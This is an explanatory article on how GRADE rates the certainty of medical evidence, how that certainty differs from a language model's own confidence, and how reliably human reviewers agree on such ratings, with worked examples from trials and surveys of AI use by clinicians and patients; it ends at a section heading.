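# Teaching language models to convey how certain medical evidence is

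## What certainty of evidence is, and how it differs from a model's confidence

In medicine, the certainty of evidence is how sure one can be that a treatment's true effect lies in a stated range, or on one side of a threshold. Reviewers rate it high, moderate, low or very low, most often with the GRADE method (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Clinicians and patients now ask large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, many of their questions about treatments, and a model's answer can sound equally confident whether the supporting studies are strong or weak. Researchers have begun to ask whether models can reliably rate the certainty of the evidence behind clinical claims, and whether training can teach them to.

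The claims "antibiotics help children with middle ear infections" and "propolis, a resin that bees make, helps people with recurrent mouth ulcers" are worded the same way, but the first has much more evidence behind it. *GRADE guidelines* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) uses it as a worked example. Ten trials with 2,791 children measured pain two to seven days after treatment started. About 257 of every 1,000 children on placebo had pain then, compared with about 185 of every 1,000 on antibiotics, and the certainty of that result is high. In the review *Efficacy and Safety of Propolis for Treating Recurrent Aphthous Stomatitis (RAS)*, all the information on at least one outcome comes from a single study with a high overall risk of bias. That study also falls short of the "optimal information size", roughly the number of patients that one adequate trial would need.

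Someone who reads both claims without any indication of their certainty can't tell which one the next study is likely to overturn. A parent weighing pain relief against a rash or diarrhoea can rely on the antibiotic figure, but a patient who spends money on propolis, or delays another treatment for it, may be acting on an effect that doesn't exist. For this sort of reason, Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt (2025), in *Assessing the certainty of the evidence in systematic reviews*, want review authors to include the limits of the evidence in their conclusions. If a model leaves those limits out when it summarises the review, its readers lose the information the review authors included for them.

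### Trials, reviews and the four levels

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to assign patients to a treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, so any difference between the groups is due to chance or the treatment. The primary outcome is the result that the researchers name in advance as the trial's main test. Naming it in advance matters because researchers who measure twenty outcomes will quite often find an encouraging result by chance.

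A confidence interval is a range of effects around the estimate that shows how far chance alone could have moved it. If researchers repeated a trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. In the ear infection trials, the risk ratio for pain at two to seven days was 0.72, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.83. Multiplying the placebo group's risk of 257 per 1,000 by 0.72 gives the 185 above, or 72 fewer children in pain per 1,000. The interval around that difference runs from 44 to 98. These intervals account only for chance, so a trial that loses track of its sickest patients can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. This is a large part of why certainty needs a separate rating.

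In a systematic review, reviewers search for all the studies on a question, using a method they set out beforehand, and appraise what they find. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of several studies into one estimate. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Processing in Support of Evidence-based Medicine*, describe meta-analysis as the most common way to combine evidence. GRADE rates the certainty of a body of evidence, meaning all the studies that bear on one outcome of one comparison. The evidence on antibiotics for ear infections therefore has several ratings. Certainty is high for pain and moderate for vomiting, diarrhoea or rash. It is also moderate for hearing, which the trials inferred from an indirect test of the eardrum.

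Reviews tend to explain the levels in almost identical words under their tables. Stripped down a little further, and close to the version in *Optimal Prandial Timing of Insulin Bolus in Youths with Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), they come to this:

- High: there is good reason to be very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.
- Moderate: the true effect is probably close to the estimate, but it could be substantially different.
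- Low: the true effect may well be substantially different from the estimate.
- Very low: the true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate.

Certainty ratings describe an estimate, but they are easy to misread as verdicts on a treatment. A treatment may work even if the certainty is very low, and high certainty doesn't mean that it works. For example, the evidence from the antibiotic trials on pain at 24 hours has a high rating, even though the interval for the risk ratio (0.78 to 1.04) includes 1, which would mean no difference.

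Certainty ratings are hard to compare when they have different targets, meaning the statements whose certainty is being rated. According to *Considerations of complexity in rating certainty of evidence in systematic reviews* (2019), reviewers may rate their confidence that there is any effect at all, that the effect lies within a given range, or that it exceeds a size they have chosen as small, moderate or large. These ratings can differ for the same data. The ear infection trials leave little doubt that antibiotics reduce pain at two to seven days. But a parent might only bother with antibiotics if they spared at least 50 children in 1,000 from pain. The interval of 44 to 98 includes values below 50, so the same ten trials support the claim that antibiotics meet this threshold a little less firmly.

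### Truth, certainty, confidence and recommendation

Whether a claim about a treatment is true depends on what the treatment does to people, while the certainty of the evidence depends on the studies done so far, and good studies can mislead. In 2001, a randomised trial with 1,548 patients in a Belgian surgical intensive care unit found that using insulin to keep blood sugar tightly within the normal range cut deaths in the unit from 8.0% to 4.6%. Guidelines then recommended the practice. In 2009, the NICE-SUGAR trial, with about 6,100 patients across many hospitals, found that tight control raised deaths within 90 days from 24.9% to 27.5%. The first trial arguably never deserved the top rating, because it took place in a single hospital, but it was randomised and found a large effect on survival, which is better support than much of medicine has. The doctors who acted on it were still probably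 wrong for most intensive care patients. A treatment can also work when the evidence for it is weak. Propolis, for example, may work well on mouth ulcers even if the only evidence is one small, flawed study.

Model confidence, by contrast, is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being right. Researchers can get it from the probabilities that the model computes for each possible next piece of text, or they can ask the model to state a percentage. This probability applies to the model's answer, even when the answer is about how weak the evidence is. For example, *Corticosteroids for improving patient-relevant outcomes in HELLP syndrome* (2024) reviews treatment for a dangerous complication of pregnancy that destroys red blood cells and injures the liver. The confidence interval for one outcome includes both large benefit and large harm, and the reviewers lowered the certainty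 rating by three levels, from high to very low. A model that is given this review and asked how certain the evidence on that outcome is should answer "very low", and it could reasonably be 99% sure of that answer.

A model can also have low confidence when the certainty of evidence is high. One that has partly memorized the ear infection review might assign only a 55% probability to its own statement that the certainty is high, but the evidence from the ten trials would be just as strong.

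People who want models to be more careful sometimes confuse the certainty of evidence with a model's confidence, and I think this is the most tempting mistake in this area.

A model trained to hedge whenever its own confidence is low will hedge about well-tested treatments that its training data seldom mentioned, and it will describe poorly tested ones without hedging when thousands of web pages praise them. Readers of a clinical answer need a stated grade, the certainty level that a model writes when asked for one, and that grade has to match the strength of the evidence from studies. The model's confidence in the grade is a useful addition because it can help readers decide when to look the matter up.

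The strength of a recommendation differs from all of these because it concerns what to do. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* (2023) separates rating the certainty of evidence, which belongs to systematic reviews, from rating the strength of recommendations, which belongs to clinical guidelines. According to Guyatt and colleagues, a guideline panel weighs the certainty of the evidence, the balance of good and bad consequences, and patients' values and preferences, and may then adjust for cost. The panel rates its recommendation as strong or weak (some panels say "conditional" instead of "weak").

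A recommendation can be weak even when the evidence is high-certainty. Antibiotics spare about 72 children in 1,000 from pain at two to seven days, but they cause vomiting, diarrhoea or a rash in about 43 more in 1,000. Sensible parents could make different choices based on those numbers, however certain the numbers are. A strong recommendation can also rest on very low-certainty evidence. In the mid-2000s the World Health Organization strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for people with H5N1 avian influenza on such evidence, because the infection was killing more than half of the people known to have it and the drug's harms were modest. A model is therefore wrong to report strong evidence just because a guideline strongly recommends a treatment.

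### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Studies of human and machine raters report their results in a handful of statistics. Raw agreement is the simplest, the share of cases in which two raters give the same rating. Its weakness is that raters who favour the same category will often agree by luck. Kappa subtracts that luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

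In an invented example, two reviewers sort 100 bodies of evidence into "moderate or better" and "low or worse". Both choose "low or worse" for 70 and "moderate or better" for 10, and they split on the other 20, ten each way. Raw agreement is 80%. But each reviewer chose "low or worse" 80 times, so if they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would be expected to agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of cases. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, and here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. When reviewers use all four levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises confusing high with very low more than confusing high with moderate. Kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree, if nearly every case falls into one category.

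F1 suits tasks where software has to find something, such as the bodies of evidence with a serious risk of bias. It combines precision, the share of the software's flags that are right, with recall, the share of the real cases that it flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If 20 bodies of evidence have the problem and the software flags 25, 15 of them correctly, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67. The software can't get a high F1 by flagging everything, which lowers precision, or by flagging only the case it rates most likely to have the problem, which lowers recall.

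When software gives each case a score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the problem scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a model whose scores all lie between 0.90 and 0.99 could have a perfect AUROC even if half of its cases were free of the problem. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true, therefore needs a separate check.

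Both F1 and AUROC are calculated against an answer key. For certainty of evidence, the key is normally a rating by human reviewers, so a high score shows that a machine reproduces their judgement, but not whether that judgement was good.

### Where clinicians and patients now get their evidence

A rating in a review does little for people who never open the review, and more and more of them ask a model instead. The largest study so far of clinicians asking models, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, covered OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. Its monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026). Clinical decisions, particularly about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of the questions, and diagnosis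 for 13.9%.

Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports a study of 952,008 clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, who often asked about matters outside their own specialty. The share of such questions ranged from 35% to 88% by specialty, with emergency medicine the highest. These are the questions on which doctors are least likely to already know that the evidence is thin. The study measured use, so it can't show whether the answers were right. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

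Survey data suggest that the habit extends well beyond one platform. In early 2026, 39% of the physicians who answered the question in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* said they used AI to summarize medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. This was the most common use in the survey.

Patients also ask chatbots about their health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for health and 22% use them for information about treatments. Among the health users, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful and 5% call it unhelpful. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI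 makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* (2026). In a Gallup survey, only about a third of recent users said they trust AI health information, yet 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider in the past 30 days.

In July 2026, the company OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, a feature that automatically labels the certainty of the literature behind an answer. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, reports that the feature adapts GRADE to work in real time and extends it to questions that have no formal appraisal. Pennic describes the labels in one place as a measure of source strength and in another as grading for clinical questions. The difference matters because GRADE rates the evidence for each outcome separately rather than rating each study as a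 whole, so the same set of trials can receive a high rating for one outcome and a lower one for another.

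## How a GRADE rating is made

To rate evidence with GRADE, reviewers first frame a question that names the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. They then choose which statement about the outcome to rate, set a starting level of certainty based on the kind of studies they found, and lower or raise it for reasons on a fixed list. The developers of GRADE spent 20 years publishing guidance on these steps, in so many papers that some of it was badly organised or out of date. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) gives this as the reason for Core GRADE, a shorter version of the method that the BMJ published as a series in 2025.

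Suppose several randomised trials have tested a drug for preventing asthma attacks. Without the drug, 100 of every 1,000 patients have an attack within a year. The pooled risk ratio is 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 1.03. Multiplying the baseline risk by these three numbers gives 80, 62 and 103 patients per 1,000, so the estimate is 20 fewer patients with an attack per 1,000, with an interval from 38 fewer to 3 more. In some of the trials, doctors and patients knew who was taking the drug.

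### The threshold and the target

A risk ratio alone can't show whether a treatment is worth having. A ratio of 0.5 could mean a patient's risk falls from 2% to 1%, or from 40% to 20%. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore has reviewers work out the absolute effect and compare it with a threshold. The threshold is either the null, which means no difference between the treatments, or the minimal important difference, the smallest change in an outcome that patients would consider important. Earlier guidance also offered thresholds for moderate and large effects, but Core GRADE leaves them out because reviewers found them hard to use and they added little.

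The target of the rating depends on where the estimate lies relative to the threshold. A reviewer who chooses the null as the threshold for the asthma drug will rate the certainty that there is a benefit, because 20 fewer attacks is on the beneficial side of zero. A reviewer who thinks patients would care about a difference of 10 attacks per 1,000 will rate the certainty that the benefit is important. If patients would only care about a difference of 25, the estimate falls short, and the reviewer will rate the certainty that the drug has little or no effect.

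The minimal important difference depends on what patients value, and reviewers often have little research on that. Many avoid the question by using the null (no effect) as their threshold, but *Rating certainty when the target threshold is the null* (Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025) explains that they can't always avoid it. In a review of corticosteroids for sepsis, 17 trials with 4,243 patients gave an estimate of 3 more gastrointestinal bleeds per 1,000, with an interval from 5 fewer to 13 more. Rating the statement "corticosteroids cause bleeding" would mislead readers when the data suggest almost no difference, so Zeng and colleagues would change the target to "little or no effect". If the reviewers think that even 13 more bleeds per 1,000 would be unimportant, the whole interval supports the new statement and they don't lower its rating. Under the original target, they would have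 lowered the rating by one level because the interval includes zero.

Raters could also assess the claim that the asthma drug does no important harm, meaning that it doesn't cause 10 or more extra attacks per 1,000. A patient who takes the drug for some other reason might want to know this. Raters using Core GRADE wouldn't normally choose this target, because the estimate is on the side of benefit. But the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* uses a broader definition, which allows a rating to express certainty that the true effect lies on one side of any particular threshold.

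### The starting level

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low, because patients who received the treatment may differ from those who didn't in ways that statistical adjustment fails to remove. The evidence on the asthma drug comes from randomised trials, so it starts at high.

Guidance differs slightly on starting ratings. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), starts both randomised and non-randomised trials at high, and only observational studies at low. Core GRADE also has exceptions. A study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and bowel perforation in 0.85 per 1,000. It had no comparison group, but hardly anyone suffers these injuries in a given month without a colonoscopy, so the study can provide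 high-certainty evidence of harm.

Reviewers can lower the rating from its starting level by one or two levels for each of the five domains, but not below "very low".

### Risk of bias

A study has a high risk of bias if flaws in its design or conduct could have pushed its result away from the truth. For example, staff may have been able to foresee which treatment the next patient would get, or many patients may have dropped out. Reviewers check each study for such flaws. To simplify the later steps, *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has them label each study as either low or high risk. Reviews differ in how many flaws they require for the "high" label. A review of stomach-protecting drugs for critically ill patients required one, a review of red meat required two out of seven, and a review of antipsychotics and fractures required three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues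 consider a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable and a higher one questionable. They concede that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

Reviewers then look at how much weight the high-risk studies carry in the pooled estimate. If these studies dominate, reviewers normally lower the rating. Guyatt and colleagues suggest that dominating could mean carrying more than 65% of the weight, or at least 55%. If low-risk studies carry a good share of the weight, reviewers compare the results of the two groups. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the low-risk trials found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day, while the high-risk trials found a reduction of 4.4 days. The reviewers relied on the low-risk trials alone and didn't lower the rating. When the two groups agree, reviewers can pool all the studies without lowering the rating, because the flaws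 seem to have had little effect on the results.

The direction of a bias also affects the rating. In unblinded trials of the malaria drug primaquine, clinicians who knew that a patient was taking an extra drug would have been quicker to blame it for symptoms. Yet the trials showed no sign that primaquine increased adverse events. The lack of blinding therefore made that conclusion more secure, so the reviewers did not lower the rating.

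Suppose the unblinded asthma trials carry 70% of the weight. Doctors who know that a patient is on the drug may be slower to diagnose an attack, which would exaggerate the benefit. This is a reason to lower the rating for "there is a benefit" by one level. It is also a reason to lower the rating for "there is no important harm" by one level, because patients on the drug may have had more attacks than the trials counted. But the same bias supports "little or no effect", since the true benefit is probably even smaller than it looks, so the reviewer has no reason to lower that rating.

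### Imprecision and the optimal information size

Imprecision is the uncertainty that comes from chance. Reviewers lower the rating if the confidence interval crosses the threshold. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues give the example of another analysis of corticosteroids for pneumonia, in which the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 6 to 52. Reviewers whose threshold is zero effect don't lower the rating, because the interval excludes zero. Reviewers who instead use a minimal important difference of 5 deaths per 1,000 don't lower it either, but those who set it at 10 do.

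Deciding whether to take off one level or two is often harder. Reviewers usually take off two if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. For example, a lower dose of corticosteroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Guyatt and colleagues also suggest choosing the wording first. If "may reduce deaths" seems a fairer summary than "likely reduces deaths", reviewers should take off two levels, because GRADE pairs "likely" with moderate certainty and "may" with low.

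On Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page, Guyatt answers a question about a similar case, in which two large, well-conducted trials with 2,950 patients gave a risk ratio for death of 0.88, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.13. If the evidence had no other problems, Guyatt would be inclined to take off two levels, because a 13% increase in the risk of death is a substantial possibility of harm. For the asthma drug, the interval reaches only 1.03, or 3 more attacks per 1,000, so taking one level off "there is a benefit" seems enough. "There is no important harm" loses no levels for imprecision, because 3 is well below the harm threshold of 10. But this depends on the baseline risk. For patients whose baseline risk is 400 per 1,000, the same risk ratio gives an interval from 152 fewer attacks to 12 more, which crosses the harm threshold, so the claim would lose a level.

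A confidence interval can also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose 20 of 200 patients on placebo have an attack in a single trial, compared with 7 of 200 on the drug. The risk ratio is 0.35, and its interval (0.15 to 0.81) excludes 1. If five more patients on the drug had an attack, the interval would run from 0.30 to 1.19 and include 1. Large effects are unusual in randomised trials, and later trials often fail to reproduce them. Core GRADE therefore adds a check on the total number of patients when the interval doesn't cross the threshold but the relative reduction in risk is implausibly large (certainly above 40%, and possibly above 30%).

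Reviewers compare this total with the optimal information size, the number of patients that a single trial would need to detect a modest effect reliably. A standard formula for the number in each group is:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the risk without the treatment and $p_2$ is the risk with it. Reviewers typically accept a 5% chance of a false positive ($\alpha$) and a 20% chance of missing a real effect ($\beta$), which makes the two $z$ terms 1.96 and 0.84. They usually assume a relative risk reduction of 20% or 25%. With a baseline risk of 10% and a reduction of 25%, the formula gives about 2,000 patients per group, or 4,000 in total. With a reduction of 20%, the total rises to about 6,400.

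The trial with 400 patients falls far short of both numbers, so its evidence would be rated down by at least one level. Under Core GRADE, reviewers consider rating down by two levels if the upper limit of the risk ratio's confidence interval is at least three times the lower limit, and here it is more than five times. For outcomes measured on a scale, such as pain scores, reviewers can use a rule of thumb of 800 patients in total.

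### Inconsistency and the I² statistic

Inconsistency is variation between study results that reviewers can't explain. For outcomes that either happen or don't, reviewers compare risk ratios, which tend to be similar across groups of patients even when absolute effects differ. They use a forest plot, a chart of each study's estimate and confidence interval, to see how far apart the estimates are, how much the intervals overlap, and whether the estimates fall on the same side of the threshold.

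*Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two invented sets of four trials whose pooled risk ratios are almost identical, at 0.73 and 0.74. In one set, every trial's ratio is between 0.71 and 0.76. In the other, two trials find that the treatment more than halves the risk, and two find that it raises the risk by 17% and 25%. Someone who sees only the pooled results would think the two sets were equally convincing.

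Many reviewers rely heavily on a statistic called I², the percentage of the variation between results that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. It is roughly:

$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effects across studies, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance that chance adds to a typical study's result. I² is a proportion, so it doesn't show how much the effects differ. Suppose the true effect of a painkiller varies between studies with a standard deviation of 2 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, too little for most patients to care about. If chance adds a standard deviation of 4 mm to each result, I² is 4 / (4 + 16), or 20%. If the studies are much larger and chance adds only 0.5 mm, I² is 4 / (4 + 0.25), or 94%, although the true effects vary by the same amount.

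In a review of injections of painkilling drugs around the joint after knee replacement, I² was about 95%, which suggests enormous inconsistency. But 12 of the 13 studies favoured the injections, so Guyatt and colleagues see no reason to lower the certainty that the injections reduce pain. They would lower the certainty that the reduction reaches 10 mm, the threshold for an important effect, because five studies fell below it and eight reached it. Their only rule of thumb for I² is that inconsistency is seldom serious when the value is below 30%.

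Before lowering a rating for inconsistency, reviewers test whether differences in patients or treatments explain why results vary between studies. They should choose no more than about three possible explanations in advance and predict the direction of each effect, because testing many will turn up false patterns by chance. If an explanation is credible, they split the evidence and rate each part separately. Core GRADE drops the option of lowering a rating by two levels for inconsistency, because its developers rarely found a good reason to use it.

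Imprecision and inconsistency both concern how far the true effect might be from the estimate, and a prediction interval can cover both. The interval is the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study would probably fall, so it gets wider when studies disagree. In *Simultaneous evaluation of the imprecision and inconsistency domains of GRADE*, Murad, Morgan and colleagues tested a rule that compares this interval with thresholds for the absolute effect. They applied the rule to 2,516 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews and compared the results with separate judgements that used confidence intervals for imprecision and statistical measures of heterogeneity for inconsistency.

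The two approaches took off the same number of levels in 59% of the meta-analyses. The prediction-interval rule took off more in 27% and fewer in 14%. Both used the same studies, so for about two in five meta-analyses the deduction depended on the choice of method. Some of the disagreement may come from the weaknesses described above in the statistical measures of heterogeneity, so the study doesn't show that the prediction-interval rule is at fault.

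### Indirectness

Evidence is indirect when the patients, treatments, comparisons or outcomes in the studies don't match the question. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) ask reviewers to judge how likely it is that the mismatch would change the effect. Differences in age or other illnesses rarely change relative effects, so reviewers usually don't lower the rating for them. A change in a virus can matter much more. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, but laboratory tests then found that the drugs worked much less well against the omicron variants. A World Health Organization panel decided the trials had become very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs.

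Evidence can also be indirect because of the treatment chosen for comparison. Seven of 49 trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, began enrolling patients in a control treatment after another trial had shown that a different treatment was better. Drug companies were the main funders of all seven. Such a trial may show convincingly that a new drug works better than an outdated treatment, but it provides only indirect evidence on whether the drug works better than the best available treatment.

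Indirect outcomes are the most likely to lower a rating by two levels. Researchers often measure a surrogate, a stand-in for the outcome that patients care about. Early trials in people with advanced kidney disease, for instance, measured calcium and phosphate rather than the broken bones and heart attacks that patients want to avoid. Guyatt and colleagues would take off two levels for that, but perhaps only one if the trials had measured bone density, which may predict fractures better. Reviewers have to judge how reliably a change in the surrogate leads to a change in the real outcome.

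Older GRADE guidance also called a comparison of two drugs "indirect" if researchers had tested each one only against a third drug. Core GRADE covers only head-to-head comparisons.

### Publication bias

Reviewers can't pool results that nobody published. Researchers examined 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies had published 37 of the 38 trials the agency considered positive, but 22 of the 36 it considered negative or questionable were unpublished. A review that used only the published trials would have overestimated how well the drugs work.

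Usually reviewers have no such list to check, so they look for indirect signs. They can plot each study's result against its precision, which should produce a funnel, with small studies scattered evenly around the large ones. If small studies with poor results seem to be missing, publication bias is a plausible explanation. But small studies may also show larger effects because they are more biased or deliver the treatment more carefully. The plot is also of little use with fewer than ten studies.

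Industry funding is another sign of publication bias. A review of flavonoids for haemorrhoids found large benefits in 11 studies, all with industry sponsors and none with more than 234 participants. Core GRADE would have reviewers consider lowering the rating for that pattern alone. Reviewers record publication bias as either "undetected" or "strongly suspected". They usually choose "undetected", which means only that they found no sign of it.

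### Raising a rating

Reviewers can raise the rating of non-randomised evidence if they found no reason to lower it. They consider adding one level if the risk ratio is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2, because hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to produce effects that large. For example, observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which would raise the rating from low to moderate.

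The other ground is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment goes with more of the effect. A gradient can mislead, as when several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. Heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause. The 2011 guidance from Guyatt and colleagues included a third ground, which Core GRADE omits, for cases where the likely differences between the groups would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

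### The final rating

If the asthma trials have no problems in the other three domains, the deductions lead to these ratings:

| Statement | Risk of bias | Imprecision | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a benefit | −1 | −1 (interval includes zero) | Low |
| There is an important benefit (at least 10 fewer attacks per 1,000) | −1 | −1 (interval includes smaller benefits) | Low |
| There is no important harm (fewer than 10 more) | −1 | 0 | Moderate |
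| There is little or no effect (a difference of less than 25) | 0 | −1 (interval includes 38 fewer) | Moderate |

Two reviews could therefore follow the rules with the same data, yet one could report that the drug may prevent attacks and the other that it probably has little or no effect on them.

Some of these deductions are also debatable. The lack of blinding would have to hide about 30 attacks per 1,000 for the true effect to be an important harm rather than the estimated 20 fewer attacks. A reviewer who finds that implausible might leave the certainty of "no important harm" at high.

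After making the deductions, reviewers are supposed to check whether the rating fits their overall impression of the evidence. On the Clarity Research page, a reviewer describes a single trial with one event in the treatment group and a handful in the control group, and worries that GRADE rates it too highly. Guyatt replies that if a rating seems too high to a thoughtful reviewer, the reviewer has misapplied GRADE, and he suggests several ways to reach a rating of very low, including taking off three levels for imprecision. For the two large trials, Guyatt would accept taking off one level for imprecision instead of two if other problems had already lowered the rating and taking off two would make it too low.

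This step prevents the absurd results that mechanical counting can produce, but it also lets reviewers choose a rating first and find the deductions afterwards. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* acknowledges that two people could reasonably rate the same evidence differently. Someone who trains a model on published ratings is therefore using judgements that the written rules don't fully determine.

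A systematic review needs only a rating for each outcome, but a guideline panel also needs an overall rating to support its recommendation. The panel usually uses the lowest rating among the outcomes it considers critical to the decision. For antibiotics in children's ear infections, the overall rating is high if the panel considers only pain critical, but moderate if it also considers side effects critical.

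### The Task Force's letter grades

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises American clinicians on screening and other preventive care, uses a single letter to express both certainty and the size of the net benefit, meaning the benefits minus the harms. The letters combine the two like this:

| Certainty of net benefit | Substantial | Moderate | Small | Zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
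| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

The letter I stands for "insufficient evidence". A grade of B can mean high certainty of a moderate net benefit, or moderate certainty of a moderate or substantial one, and the letter doesn't show which. GRADE panels report the strength of a recommendation and the certainty of the evidence separately. The two are still related, since panels generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate (Guyatt 2025, *Core GRADE 7*).

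The Task Force gives breast cancer screening a B grade. *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter to the editor in The BMJ, argues that the screening trials lacked proper control groups and that a grade of I would be more appropriate. The letter disputes the Task Force's certainty, which the B alone doesn't show. Readers have to look for it in the text of the 2024 recommendation, which reports moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit.

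The Task Force can give a D when it is highly certain that a service does no good, so the letters are also not a scale of evidence from strong to weak. A person or model that translated A as high certainty and D as very low certainty would report such strong evidence against a service as weak.

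## How far human raters agree, and what their grades predict

Models that rate evidence are usually scored against published human ratings, so their scores depend partly on how consistent the human raters were. Several research groups have measured this consistency by having two or more reviewers rate the same evidence independently. Agreement ranged from almost none to near-perfect, but some of that range comes from the choice of statistic.

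### Agreement between reviewers

*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) reports one of the more encouraging results on agreement between raters. Ten students of health research methodology and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group did two training exercises, then separately rated the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. With GRADE, the reliability coefficient for two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the Working Group members.

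All the raters gave their impressions before applying GRADE, so part of the gain may come from looking at the evidence twice. Still, the Working Group members were no more consistent than the students when both relied on impressions, which suggests the procedure helped more than expertise did. Mustafa and colleagues also paired raters at random and asked each pair to agree on a rating, but this didn't improve reliability.

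Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, found much weaker agreement when they applied GRADE to three of their own reviews. Two people rated each review separately, and all had at least four years' experience with systematic reviews. The table shows kappa, or the percentage of cases in which the two raters agreed if kappa could not be calculated because one of them gave the same answer every time.

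| | Bronchiolitis (51 ratings) | Rotator cuff tears (24 ratings) | Hip fracture pain (36 ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Inconsistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Indirectness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Imprecision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall rating | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

Raters had trouble judging imprecision in all three reviews. Many comparisons had no meta-analysis, so the raters had no pooled confidence interval to compare with a threshold. Often they had no accepted threshold either. They were also unsure whether the usual minimum number of patients applied when a result showed no difference between treatments.

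The raters agreed most on inconsistency, probably because they used the same rule of thumb. When a meta-analysis was available, they generally called results inconsistent if I² was above 50% and consistent if it was below 20%. Core GRADE now warns against relying on I² this way, and reviewers who share a poor rule will agree while making the same mistakes.

Experienced professionals can disagree just as much. In *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach* (2012), Berkman, Lohr and colleagues gave ten exercises to 22 reviewers, nearly all from the centres that prepare evidence reviews for the US government. The reviewers used the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's version of GRADE to rate evidence on the benefits and harms of drugs for depression and rheumatoid arthritis. Their agreement on the overall rating was "slight", a label that usually means a kappa between 0.01 and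 0.20. Agreement was hardly better on the exercises that included only randomised trials.

The same reviewers agreed more on the separate domains than on the overall rating, and pairs who agreed on the domains weren't noticeably more likely to agree overall, so combining the domains seems to have added disagreement. Agreement on risk of bias in randomised trials was "substantial", but Berkman and colleagues had told the reviewers whether each study was good, fair or poor, which made that judgement easier. Their later article on the project, *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence* (2013), concludes that the instructions may be sufficient for randomised trials with a meta-analysis. Reviewers agreed less when they had to combine different kinds of studies or different measures of an outcome, or when the treatments seemed to have the same effect.

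Some disagreement is unavoidable with any four-level scale. Certainty varies continuously, and *Methods for the Development of Healthcare Practice Recommendations* describes dividing it into categories as somewhat arbitrary. Two reviewers with almost the same view of some trials may still choose different levels if the evidence lies near a boundary.

### Why the coefficients can't be compared directly

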